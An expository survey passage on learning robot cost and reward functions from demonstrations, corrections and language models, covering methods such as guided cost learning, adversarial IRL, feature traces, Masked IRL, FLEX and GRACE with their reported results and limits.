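The best network reduces the three-second error by 10%. It can express more because its cost is not a sum over time steps and can depend on patterns such as braking and then accelerating again. But how the cost was fitted mattered more than its form. With the same planner, Levine and Koltun's local Gaussian approximation gave an error of 0.987 m, and Xu and colleagues' fitting procedure reduced it to 0.786 m. Sampling motions according to their probability, instead of always taking the lowest-cost motion, reduced the error further to the 0.637 m in the table.

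The recordings came from repeated trips along one stretch of highway, and Xu and colleagues split them randomly into training and test sets. A network that had memorised how people drive on that stretch would do well on this test. The 10% figure is therefore weak evidence that the network's cost would be better than the weighted sum on a different road.

### Guided cost learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, went further and removed the hand-written features. Their cost is

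c(x, u) = ‖A y + b‖² + w ‖u‖²,  with y = f(x),

where x is the state, u the motor torques and f a small neural network. The network computes up to 100 learned features y, and the matrix A and vector b turn them into a cost. Training alternates between the cost and a controller. The robot tries the task with its current controller, and the method adjusts the network so that the demonstrations become cheaper relative to the robot's attempts. It then adjusts the controller to lower the new cost, and the robot tries again. The attempts also serve to estimate the normalizing constant, so the method does not need a model of the robot's dynamics.

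Such a network is badly underdetermined. For a simulated task of inserting a peg into a hole, it had about 16,000 parameters. The 20 demonstrations lasted 100 steps each and involved seven torques, which makes 14,000 numbers. To narrow the choice, Finn and colleagues added two regularisers, penalties on the shape of the cost. Writing cₜ for the cost of the state at step t, they are

g_rate = Σₜ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]²,
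g_progress = Σₜ [max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)]².

The rate penalty applies to both demonstrations and robot attempts, and favours a cost that changes at a constant rate along the motion. If the cost of four successive states is 10, 8, 6 and 4, the penalty is zero. If it is 10, 9, 5 and 4, the penalty is 18, although the total drop is the same. The progress penalty applies only to demonstrations. Finn and colleagues say it is meant to make the cost fall at every step, because a person reaching for a target usually keeps getting closer. As printed, the formula penalises only increases of more than 1 per step. If the 1 were added instead of subtracted, the formula would penalise every step on which the cost failed to fall by at least 1.

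These penalties had a large effect in simulated reaching and peg insertion. The rate penalty improved performance in all four settings that Finn and colleagues tested, and the progress penalty improved it in three. Without the rate penalty, the robot failed to get the peg into the hole.

On a real two-armed robot, the researchers guided one arm by hand to demonstrate two tasks. In the first, the robot had to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. In the second, it had to pour almonds from one cup into another, whose position it could learn only from camera images. The scores are the success rate for the plate and, for pouring, the share of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup:

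| Task and cost | Controller learned together with the cost | New controller optimized for the finished cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plate, network | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, network | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine cost | 0% | Not reported |

The affine cost uses the raw inputs in place of the learned features y, so it is a quadratic function of the state and still a linear cost in the sense used so far, with squares and products of the inputs as its features. Under such a cost, the cup's preferred orientation varies in proportion to the hand's position, so the cup would start to tip well before it reached the target. A network can represent "upright until the target, then tilt", and the result of 0% against 84.7% is good evidence that a richer family of costs was necessary here.

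The drop from 84.7% to 34% matters more for the question of what a person values. In the middle column, the robot practised at the new cup position while it was still learning the cost, and the researchers kept the resulting controller. In the last column, they tested re-optimization by keeping the cost and optimizing a controller from scratch. Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex skills the learned cost explains the demonstrations only locally, and they suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost. This is sensible if the goal is to pour almonds into a cup, but it gives up on recovering a cost function valid elsewhere. The plate task passed the re-optimization test, though the new slot lay between slots that people had demonstrated.

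### What the designer still chose

Finn and colleagues say that their method needs no hand-designed cost features. No one wrote a formula for gentle placement, and their own attempt to do so had produced a motion that cracked a plate. But the designer made several other decisions that limit or steer the learned cost:

| Choice | Effect on what learning can find |
|---|---|
| For the plate, the network's inputs are the gripper's pose and velocity relative to the target | No preference about the elbow's position or about other dishes in the rack |
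| For pouring, a separately trained network reduces each image to two points | No preference about anything in the image that the two points do not track |
| The weight w on squared torque is fixed | No separate estimate of how much effort matters |
| The cost should change at a constant rate | A bias against sudden jumps, such as an all-or-nothing rule |
| The cost should fall throughout a demonstration | A bias towards explaining every movement as progress |

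Measuring the gripper's pose relative to the target nearly supplies the goal feature, because the squared length of the position input is the squared distance to the goal. The network only has to learn how the slot affects the cost, not that it matters. Finn and colleagues tried to learn a cost directly from image pixels, but failed because the problem was too underdetermined.

In the maximum entropy model, a more consistent demonstrator has larger weights on every cost term. If the torque weight w is fixed, only the network's part of the cost can grow, so a very consistent person will look like someone who hardly minds effort.

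The progress penalty acts much like a feature. It favours costs that measure how far the task has advanced, which suits placing a plate but not wiping a table, where the hand keeps returning to the same states and a cost that depends only on the state cannot keep falling. The penalty can also cause a detour to be mistaken for progress. When someone moves a cup sideways to avoid a laptop, it favours a cost in which the sideways position is closer to completion, whether or not the person would go there without the laptop. Unlike a feature, the penalty is not a term in the learned cost that someone could inspect afterwards.

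### Costs that depend on the training conditions

A flexible cost brings a further ambiguity even when its inputs are right. Let r(s, a, s′) be the reward for moving from state s to state s′ with action a, and let γ be the discount on future rewards. For any function h of the state, the reward

r(s, a, s′) + γh(s′) − h(s)

has the same optimal behaviour as r. The progress feature that cancelled when all motions had the same end points is an example, with γ = 1 and h equal to minus the distance to the goal. In a linear cost, such a term appears only if the features can produce it. A network can produce one for practically any h.

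Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the learned reward can depend on states and actions without restriction, their basic method converges to the logarithm of the probability with which the expert takes each action in each state. Such a reward favours whatever the expert did, so it can fail when conditions change. Suppose an expert steers a cart to a goal on the right, and the cart's left and right controls are then swapped. The learned reward still favours the "right" command, which now drives the cart away from the goal. A reward for being at the goal would still work after the swap.

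Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal behaviour as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered. They prove that a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state. If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics satisfy a technical condition, any state-only reward that explains the expert's behaviour is disentangled. Their method therefore splits the learned function into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) and keeps only g. In their transfer tests, g still led to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after the dynamics changed, while methods that did not account for ambiguity in the reward failed.

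The remedy is to restrict the inputs of the cost, which is again the designer's decision. A state-only cost cannot contain squared torque, and it can contain acceleration only if the state does. When a person cares about effort, this restriction excludes their true cost. The network in guided cost learning also depends only on the state, and torque enters through a weight that is fixed during learning.

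### Recent neural costs

*Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used demonstrations by a trained controller to learn neural network rewards for running and hopping on standard simulated robots, and it outperformed competing methods. It evaluated the rewards on the same tasks they were learned from, which measures imitation but not transfer.

Much of the recent work treats the cost as an energy, a function that is low for likely behaviour. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) groups maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning with two imitation methods, implicit behavioural cloning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). The methods differ mainly in which energy they fit and how. GAIL does not produce a usable cost. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from the robot's, and Fu and colleagues point out that after perfect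 training the classifier returns 0.5 for everything.

*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) applies a diffusion policy to robot manipulation. A diffusion policy is a controller that turns random numbers into an action by removing noise step by step. Ji and colleagues make each step follow the downhill slope of a learned energy E(a, s). To train it, they add noise to demonstrated actions and adjust the energy until its slope points back to the originals. On five tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark, their controller succeeded 93.8% of the time on average, compared with 91.2% for an ordinary diffusion policy. On the hardest task, hanging up a tool, the success rates were 84.2% and 77.2%. Their controller also lost less performance than the methods it was compared with as the starting positions moved further from the demonstrated ones.

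The theory behind the method makes clear what the energy represents. If the expert follows the maximum entropy model, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the total reward to expect from then on, including a bonus for randomness. The normalizing constant depends only on s, so it disappears when one takes the slope with respect to a. Integrating the slope gives

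E(a, s) = −βQ(s, a) + c(s),

with an unknown c(s) for each state. Ji and colleagues prove that the energy ranks the actions within a state correctly but leaves comparisons between states ambiguous. If someone carries a cup past a laptop, an ideal fit reveals which way they prefer to move at each point, but not whether they would rather be at one point than another. Q also includes everything that happens later under the demonstrated dynamics, so the energy is entangled in Fu and colleagues' sense.

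The unknown c(s) interfered with training in practice. When Ji and colleagues trained new controllers with the raw energy as the reward, learning stalled early. When they subtracted the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state, the controllers performed almost as well as those trained with a detailed hand-made reward. Adding a signal for task completion worked best. These controllers learned the same tasks that people had demonstrated, so the result shows that the energy is a good training signal for those tasks but doesn't show whether it would transfer to a different task or arm.

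### Whether flexible costs remove the limit

The case against relying on flexibility alone has three premises:

1. A larger family of costs can contain the true cost when a small one does not.
2. Demonstrations constrain the cost only near the demonstrated motions.
3. Everywhere else, the inputs, the regularisers and the choice of training scenes determine the cost.

If all three hold, flexible costs are no longer limited to a short list of formulas, but the designer's other decisions limit them instead.

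Few dispute that a larger family of cost functions helps. The two-link arm and the pouring task both needed a nonlinear cost. But the benefit depends on the inputs, since a network that does not receive the cup's angle cannot assign a lower cost to an upright cup.

In the cup example, the first person passes at y = 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A flexible cost, which can take any value at each y, has to follow 200(y − 0.5)² near these demonstrations. Suppose it levels off at 10, so that every path more than about 0.22 away from 0.5 has a cost of exactly 10. For y between −1 and 2, raising this plateau to infinity would make each demonstration only about 0.1% more probable, and 100 demonstrations together only 10% more probable. The demonstrations establish that the distant paths are worse than the usual one, but provide almost no information about how those paths compare with each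 other. If a vase then blocks everything between 0.2 and 0.8, the flexible cost assigns the same value to a wide detour and the path at y = 0, which hits the laptop.

A linear cost with a laptop feature would give an answer, because it applies a weight learned at one distance to all distances and all laptops. That extrapolation is also an assumption, and it fails for someone who protects their own laptop but not the broken one on the shelf, but a reader can see it in the formula, which isn't possible with a network. More generally, rewards that fit the same demonstrations can lead to different optimal behaviour in a new environment, and the demonstrations don't determine which behaviour to use. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) describes this problem and proposes planning with an average over the compatible rewards. Someone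 still has to decide how much each reward counts in the average.

The methods provide evidence for the third premise. Whether a peg goes into the hole depends on a regulariser, and whether a reward still works after the dynamics change depends on whether it may use the action as an input. Adding more inputs does not solve the problem, because the learned reward can use irrelevant inputs in place of relevant ones. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) studied this in networks that learn from comparisons between motions instead of demonstrations. In a simulated feeding task, the learned reward relied on a quantity that was only correlated with successful feeding in the training data. Under that reward, moving behind the patient's head scored higher than feeding the patient.

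### More data, varied scenes and pretrained vision

Defenders of flexible costs can accept all three premises and still argue that better data shrinks the undetermined part of the cost. Finn and colleagues propose training on successive new versions of a task until the cost fits throughout the state space. Networks pretrained on large image collections could also supply the cost's inputs, so designers wouldn't have to list them.

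More data of the same kind helps least. The 44,000 highway recordings determine the cost very precisely for one stretch of road, but they do not determine it for roads with junctions or cyclists. In the cup example, going from 100 to 10,000 demonstrations at y = 0.5 would show that the plateau has to be higher than 10, but not how to rank the paths beyond it.

*TW-CRL* (2025) used a simulated maze in which all demonstrations led to goals in a single cell. When the goal could appear in any cell, the method's average return fell from 253 to 221, while GAIL's fell from 159 to 55. This is a good result for a learned reward, but the goals also moved during training, so the learner could practise with them, as the robot in guided cost learning practised at the new cup position. The experiment therefore does not test a finished cost in a scene new to the learner.

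The most favourable evidence comes from a small wheeled robot that drives through city streets and parks without a detailed map. *CREStE* (Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to reproduce the features of large pretrained vision models and arrange them in a top-down map of the ground. A second network, with half a million parameters, learned from three hours of expert driving to use this map to assign a reward to each spot. On a 1.9 km route in an area absent from the training data, a human had to intervene once. The strongest competitor, which combined learned terrain preferences with geometric costs, needed 48 interventions before it ran out of time.

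This result weakens the objection about inputs. No one wrote a feature for kerb gaps or crosswalk markings, yet the robot followed preferences about both. A separate comparison shows how much the demonstrations left open. Zhang and colleagues trained the same reward network, on the same pretrained features, with and without counterfactuals, which are alternative paths that a person has marked as unacceptable. To obtain them, they looked for scenes where the learned reward led to a different path from the expert's, generated other routes to the same goal, and asked the operator which ones were bad. The numbers are interventions per 100 metres at three places absent from the training data:

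| Place | Planner that considers only geometry | Learned from demonstrations | Demonstrations and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherlock South | 7.80 | 2.41 | 0.86 |
| Trader Joe's | 12.05 | 10.49 | 3.73 |
| Hemphill Park | 13.21 | 8.57 | 0.00 |

Each run covered only about 100 metres, and each system drove it twice, so single entries are uncertain, but the pattern is consistent. Pretrained features and demonstrations, without counterfactuals, beat the geometric planner everywhere, though only narrowly at Trader Joe's. Adding counterfactuals removed about 70% of the remaining interventions on average, in both familiar and unfamiliar places. The features already contained the relevant information, but the demonstrations had not shown which features mattered. A marked path provides a judgment about a route the expert did not take, which is missing on the plateau in the cup example.

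The designers still set the weight of reaching the goal by hand, to a tenth of the weight of the learned cost, and they report that this balance causes problems where directions to the goal are sporadic. They also based the reward on a single moment's observations, so two scenes that look the same get the same reward, even if a pedestrian is about to step forward in one and has just stopped to let the robot pass in the other.

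## Features taught by people or drawn from language models

Zhang and colleagues' robot benefited from the paths that operators marked as unacceptable because those paths contained information that the demonstrations lacked. Other methods collect extra information about the features themselves, from people or language models, and use demonstrations or corrections mainly to set the weights. In many of these methods the cost is still a short weighted sum, but the designer no longer has to think of every term in advance.

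### Feature traces

When a person pushes a robot in a way that its existing features cannot explain, *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* has the robot ask for feature traces. A feature trace is a short motion along which the missing feature's value keeps falling, from high to low. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person holds the arm above the laptop and guides it outwards until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions. The person doesn't have to put a number on closeness, which people do unreliably.

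A small neural network φ then learns a value for every state from the order of the states along the traces. The probability that state s has a higher value than state s′ is

P(s ≻ s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′)),

so a value that is higher by 2 gives a probability of 88%. In their 2022 extension of the method, Bobu and colleagues write the loss as L = L_order + λ L_ends, with

L_order = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′), over pairs from one trace in which s comes before s′,
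L_ends = −Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)], over pairs of first states and pairs of last states from different traces.

L_ends is lowest when the two states have equal values. Without this term, each trace could have its own scale, and a spot just above the laptop could get a different value from one half a metre above it, although both are directly over the keyboard. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the extension, contains 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give the network 4,650 ordered pairs and 90 pairs of end points.

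The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then updates the weight using the push it could not explain.

Traces let the person set the radius, which the penalty sphere left to the designer, because the radius is determined by where the traces end. But the traces provide only an order of states, so the network and the loss determine the spacing between values. If someone teaches distance to a goal, for example, squared distance and logarithmic distance rank the states along every trace the same way, so the traces cannot show whether the last centimetre matters to this person.

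An expert taught six features to a real seven-joint arm. The researchers compared each learned feature with its true formula at 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table and closeness to a stationary laptop. The hardest feature penalised being above either of two objects and, less strongly, passing between them. The network learned only its general shape, and for some traces the expert had to specify what fraction of the feature's full range they started or ended at.

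The network's input was either the positions of the joints and objects or the orientation of the hand, because with both it picked up accidental correlations between them. So for each feature, someone who already knew what it was about chose the relevant half of the state.

The main comparison was between a reward learned with traces and a neural cost learned from demonstrations. The true reward gave equal weight to two features and none to a third, and the robot lacked one of the two weighted features. The first method used up to ten traces and some pushes. The neural cost was learned from up to ten demonstrations, each about twice as long as a trace, and its network could also use the known features. The reward learned with traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data and kept improving as data increased, while the neural cost did not steadily improve. Motions planned with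 it for 100 new pairs of start and goal also scored better under the true reward. This is good evidence that traces are efficient when the person knows what is missing. Learning from demonstrations was harder because the missing feature also had to be identified from them.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features with ten traces each, using a mouse to drag a simulated arm. Their features were much closer to the expert's than to a random network. Rewards built on them were still more accurate than the neural cost, even though the neural cost had an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. The extension also tested a harder case, in which the robot starts with no features and people teach it all of them before giving demonstrations. Traces usually did better there too, but their advantage was less clear when novices taught the features.

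The researchers told the participants which features to teach, but someone who has just pushed a robot away may know only that the motion felt wrong. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* acknowledges that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort, and that an all-or-nothing rule is awkward to teach through feature values that fall gradually. The method also learns only features of the state, so people can't use it to teach a preference for low effort.

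### Features from similarity judgements

People who cannot name what they care about may still notice when two motions are alike. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show a person three motions and ask which two are most similar. A network turns each motion ξ into a short list of numbers, φ(ξ), which serve as features. Let d be the squared distance between two such lists. If the person judges motions 1 and 2 to be similar and motion 3 to be the odd one out, the loss is

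max(0, d(1,2) − d(1,3) + α) + max(0, d(1,2) − d(2,3) + α).

The loss reaches zero when motions 1 and 2 are closer to each other than either is to motion 3, by at least α. Two motions that both stay low and avoid the laptop should end up close together even if they cross the table in different directions.

Distances do not determine which feature each output represents, because rotating all the lists together leaves every distance unchanged. One output could be a mixture of height and laptop distance, and another the complementary mixture. This does not limit a linear cost, because a weighted sum of the mixtures can equal any weighted sum of the originals. But the individual weights are no longer interpretable, and it makes little sense to require that they be nonnegative or to favour solutions with few nonzero weights.

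In simulation, a simulated person answered questions about a robot arm's motions according to four hand-written features: height above the table, cup orientation, distance to a laptop and distance to a human. Each motion was represented by 2,037 raw numbers. After 100 answers, the learned features were no more useful for predicting preferences than those of a random network. After 1,000, they predicted the four true features better than every alternative tested, and rewards built on them predicted new preferences more accurately. The alternatives included features learned without human input and from other simulated people's preferences. A random network was often a better starting point than features trained on preferences, probably because those features had picked up accidental correlations.

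Ten people then gave 100 answers each, in a scene where only the table and the laptop mattered. A network trained on all the answers predicted these two features about twice as well as a random network. It also helped predict the preferences of people whose answers were left out of its training, which suggests that a household would not have to answer a thousand questions itself. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation. Some participants struggled when two motions matched in height but not in distance to the laptop. Their answers then depended on how much each feature mattered to them, although the questions were supposed to reveal features independently of preferences.

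### A learned feature beside hand-written ones

A learner can also keep the designer's list and add to it. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, use the reward

r(x) = w · φ(x) + v ψ(x),

where φ contains four hand-written driving features (staying in lane, keeping speed, heading, and avoiding the other car) and ψ is a single feature computed by a neural network. Drivers compare pairs of simulated motions, and the model assigns motion A a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))) of being preferred to motion B, where R is the total reward. Training adjusts the network and the weights until these probabilities match the drivers' choices.

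Fifteen licensed drivers each made 100 comparisons for training and another 75 for testing, answering according to their own preferences. The extra feature improved prediction by 2% to 21% for every driver except the one whose choices the four hand-written features already predicted best. The best motions also varied between drivers when the extra feature was included, whereas with the hand-written features alone they were nearly the same for everyone except one driver who had often chosen to go backwards.

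The network could still learn only from its inputs, which were lateral position, heading, speed and distance to the other car. This distance can be the same whether a car is ahead of the other or behind it, so ψ could not distinguish the two. After Katz and colleagues added an input that shows whether the gap along the road is growing or shrinking, one driver turned out to prefer being in front. Without inspecting a map of the learned feature, a designer might never have noticed that this input was missing.

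The new feature also overlapped with the old ones. For most drivers ψ rewarded driving straight, but for some it favoured turning right, and the hand-written heading feature cancelled this. For those drivers, the weight on heading partly reflects a correction to the network, so it no longer shows how much the driver cares about heading. Adding a learned feature can therefore change what the weights on hand-written features mean, even though their formulas stay the same.

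The choice of motions also limits what the comparisons can reveal. The drivers saw only motions that were optimal, at least locally, for some weighting of the four hand-written features. A preference for gentle braking, for example, can be detected only when those motions happen to differ in how they brake.

### Instructions that narrow the inputs

A spoken instruction often names the object that matters. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses instructions to limit what a neural reward may depend on. A robot arm hands over a coffee mug, and the state has 19 components: three for the hand's position, nine for its rotation, three each for the positions of a person and a laptop, and one for the height of the table. The reward network receives this state and an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop".

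A language model reads the instruction and a description of the state, and sets mⱼ to 1 for each component that matters and to 0 for the rest. The training loss then adds a penalty to the usual maximum entropy loss:

L = L_IRL + λ L_mask,
L_mask = average of Σₜ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(sₜ with noise added to component j) − r(sₜ)|.

The average runs over the demonstrations. If the reward changes when an irrelevant component changes, the loss increases.

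In the cup example, such a penalty would count against the false explanation that the person dislikes the table. The mask for "Stay away from the laptop" marks the table as irrelevant, but under the weights (1, −2/3), moving the table half a unit towards a cup at y = 0.5 changes the cost by 0.83. However, the penalty has no effect on a cost such as 200(y − 0.5)², which depends only on the cup's position, because the mask has to keep that position. Ruling out this cost still requires demonstrations with the laptop in different places.

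In simulation, a network that received the instruction without a mask needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to match the accuracy of Masked IRL. Setting the irrelevant components to zero required up to 33% more demonstrations. Zeroing also did poorly when the language model made the masks, because the network could not use a component wrongly marked as irrelevant. With the penalty, the network can still use such a component if the demonstrations support it strongly enough.

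People also give vague instructions, such as "Stay away" or just "Table". To interpret them, a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and proposes complete instructions. In 76.4% of cases, its proposals included the intended one. Hwang and colleagues measured how well the masks matched the correct ones:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
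| Clarified by the model | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

Precision is the share of marked components that matter, recall is the share of components that matter that the model marked, and F1 combines the two. With low precision, the reward can still depend on some irrelevant components, which reduces the mask's benefit. Low recall is worse, because training then discourages the reward from using something the person cares about. Clarifying the instructions improved F1 only by raising precision. Recall fell slightly, but only by about one standard error.

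For the real arm, two experts guided the robot through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to pick the best motion from a test set and measured how much true reward this choice lost, for preferences not used in training. Compared with using no masks, the language model's masks reduced this loss by 44.8% and perfect masks reduced it by 59.4%, so the language model's masks achieved about three quarters of the improvement possible with perfect masks. Picking from a fixed set is easier than re-optimization, in which a planner may find a motion that the learned reward wrongly rates highly.

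The simulated preferences came from five hand-written features: distance to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. Each feature had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 242 combinations, excluding all zeros. Every simulated preference was therefore one that a designer had already thought of, and a correct mask always existed. No mask can capture the preference of someone who minds a tilted mug only when it is full, because there is no component for the amount of coffee.

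### Language models that write and edit features

A mask selects the inputs from which the reward network learns a formula. A language model can also write the formula directly. Peng and colleagues give the model a demonstration and the best motion under the robot's current reward. The model names one feature that could explain the difference and writes code to compute it, and maximum entropy learning sets the weights. If the new best motion still differs too much from the demonstration, the process repeats.

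They tested this on a simulated arm with one missing feature at a time, and moved the relevant object after training. The scores are true rewards on a scale from 0 for the worst motion to 1 for the best:

| Missing feature | Proposed features, learned weights | Model writes features and weights without demonstrations | Reward learned from the full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to laptop | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
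| Height above table | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Cup orientation | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Distance to human | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Choosing motions at random scored between 0.34 and 0.38, so learning directly from the state gained almost nothing. The standard errors reach 0.15, so demonstrations clearly improved on the language model's unaided guess only for the laptop. The published prompt for the arm also gives hints by describing the cup as fragile, ceramic and at risk of slipping, which is a good reason to carry it low. In the prompt for a mobile robot in the same study, the designer asked for continuous features only, which again excludes all-or-nothing rules.

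A method that only adds features will accumulate ones it no longer needs. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) therefore presents FLEX, a system in which a language model can also broaden or remove features. After a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the model can add a laptop feature, broaden it to all electronics, and remove a feature for an irrelevant bowl. The feature weights are then learned from demonstrations.

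In seven small navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the same scale. Peng and colleagues' method, which can only add features, scored as low as 0.59, and a method that starts from a long list and only removes features scored as low as 0.43. Having the model rewrite the whole list in one step gave unpredictable results, from 0.64 to 0.99. In tests with a simulated arm, the objects changed between five corrections. FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and maintained its performance, while the other methods got worse as irrelevant features accumulated.

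Twelve people then typed corrections for the simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method on task performance, understanding what they meant, and avoiding unintended consequences. But the researchers, rather than the participants, chose the goal for each task, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed the participants a motion that achieved it.

Such goals suit a language model because most people share them. The FLEX study acknowledges that its method fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For someone who wants to protect only their own laptop, broadening "my laptop" to "electronics" replaces a correct feature with a wrong one. FLEX also ignores what an instruction implies about weights, so "Stay even further away", which names no new feature, has no direct effect on the laptop feature's weight.

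*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) keeps the features and weights but changes which objects they apply to. A language model compares demonstrations with default motions and summarises the person's intention. When new objects appear, it decides whether each one plays the same role as an object from training. If the intention is to keep liquids away from electronics, a phone can take the laptop's place in the existing distance feature. On four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by the meaning of their names. But one demonstration can fit several intentions. Someone who packs a paintbrush may be collecting art supplies, which include modelling clay, or only painting supplies. A wrong guess about the intention leads to wrong decisions about new objects, even if the original weights were correct.

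Hand-written features can also change with context. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), by Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, applies a learned function of the feature and the state to each feature before weighting it. Distance to a stove could then count only while the stove is hot. The learned function determines when the stove counts as hot, while the weight still sets how much avoiding hot things matters relative to other goals. This avoids the need for a separate feature for every situation, as long as the state includes the stove's temperature.

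### Searching for whole reward programs

In Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, the language model writes the entire reward as a Python program, including its constants and the way its terms combine. The search has three steps:

1. The model sees expert motions and random ones, and writes a first set of programs.
2. A score ranks the programs. The model receives the code of a good program together with states that it scores badly, and writes a revised version. The best programs survive, and this repeats for many rounds.
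3. A controller trains on the best program. Its motions join the examples of non-expert behaviour, and the search resumes.

The score of a reward r is

f(r) = average of log D over expert states + average of log(1 − D) over other states,
D = exp r(s) / (exp r(s) + π(a | s)),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the controller takes action a in state s. A program scores well if it gives high rewards to expert states and low rewards to the others. Fu and colleagues use the same form of D to train neural rewards.

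Sapora and colleagues tested the search on four simulated robots that have to move forwards, and trained a controller on each learned reward. The numbers are average returns under the true reward:

| Robot | Trained on the true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 200 demonstrations | Fu and colleagues' method, 200 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
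| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

On the first three robots, the programs did about as well as the neural methods or better, although several of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. They did worse on the humanoid, and Sapora and colleagues suspect this is because language models struggle to reason about the long lists of numbers that describe its state. Each task took about 2,000 calls to a language model.

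Returns on the same tasks show that a program is a good training signal, but they don't show that it contains the terms of the true reward. The reward code for these robots is also public, so it may have been in the language models' training data. The researchers added three new levels to a set of maze tasks to reduce this risk.

When a program scored well but the controller still learned badly, the researchers told the language model to make the reward rise steadily along expert motions. This introduces the same bias as the progress penalty in guided cost learning. But a person can read the program, so someone who knows that the demonstrator ignores the table can delete a line that rewards distance from the table.

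### What each method needs

These approaches require different things from the person, the robot and the language model:

| Approach | Input in the experiments | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Feature traces | About 4 to 10 traces per simple feature | The person knows what is missing and can show it getting weaker |
| Similarity judgements | Several hundred answers, which people can share | The motions shown differ in the features that matter |
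| Learned feature from preferences | 100 comparisons per person | The motions shown differ in the missing feature |
| Masked IRL | Demonstrations with instructions, about ten per preference | The language model identifies the right components |
| Proposed or edited features | A few demonstrations, with typed corrections for FLEX | The language model guesses what the person means |
| GRACE | Demonstrations, random motions and about 2,000 model calls | The language model finds a program that fits for the right reason |

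All of these methods also need a state that contains the relevant quantity, such as how full a cup is. If the state lacks it, adding a camera or a force sensor may help more than any change to the learning method.

When the state is rich enough, traces and language models have nearly opposite strengths. A language model can propose "keep coffee away from electronics" with almost no human effort, because many people have written about spilling coffee on laptops. It has no basis for proposing that a particular person avoids the corner of a table because they once bruised a hip there. That person could teach the feature with a few traces, since the method also works for uncommon preferences, but they would first have to realise that the robot's features don't account for the corner.

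The masks in Masked IRL and the features in FLEX came from GPT-4o, which newer models have surpassed. A stronger model should avoid some of these errors, such as mistakes with clear instructions and long lists of numbers, but it still cannot infer an unusual preference that the person has neither stated nor shown.

In most of the experiments, the researchers also did the hardest part of the problem themselves by deciding which features mattered. They then tested whether participants, simulated people or language models could convey those features to the robot. The results show that a robot can learn a feature once someone has identified it, which is an improvement on a fixed list. They are weaker evidence about preferences that nobody on the research team anticipated. The driving study came closest to testing those, because its participants followed their own taste.
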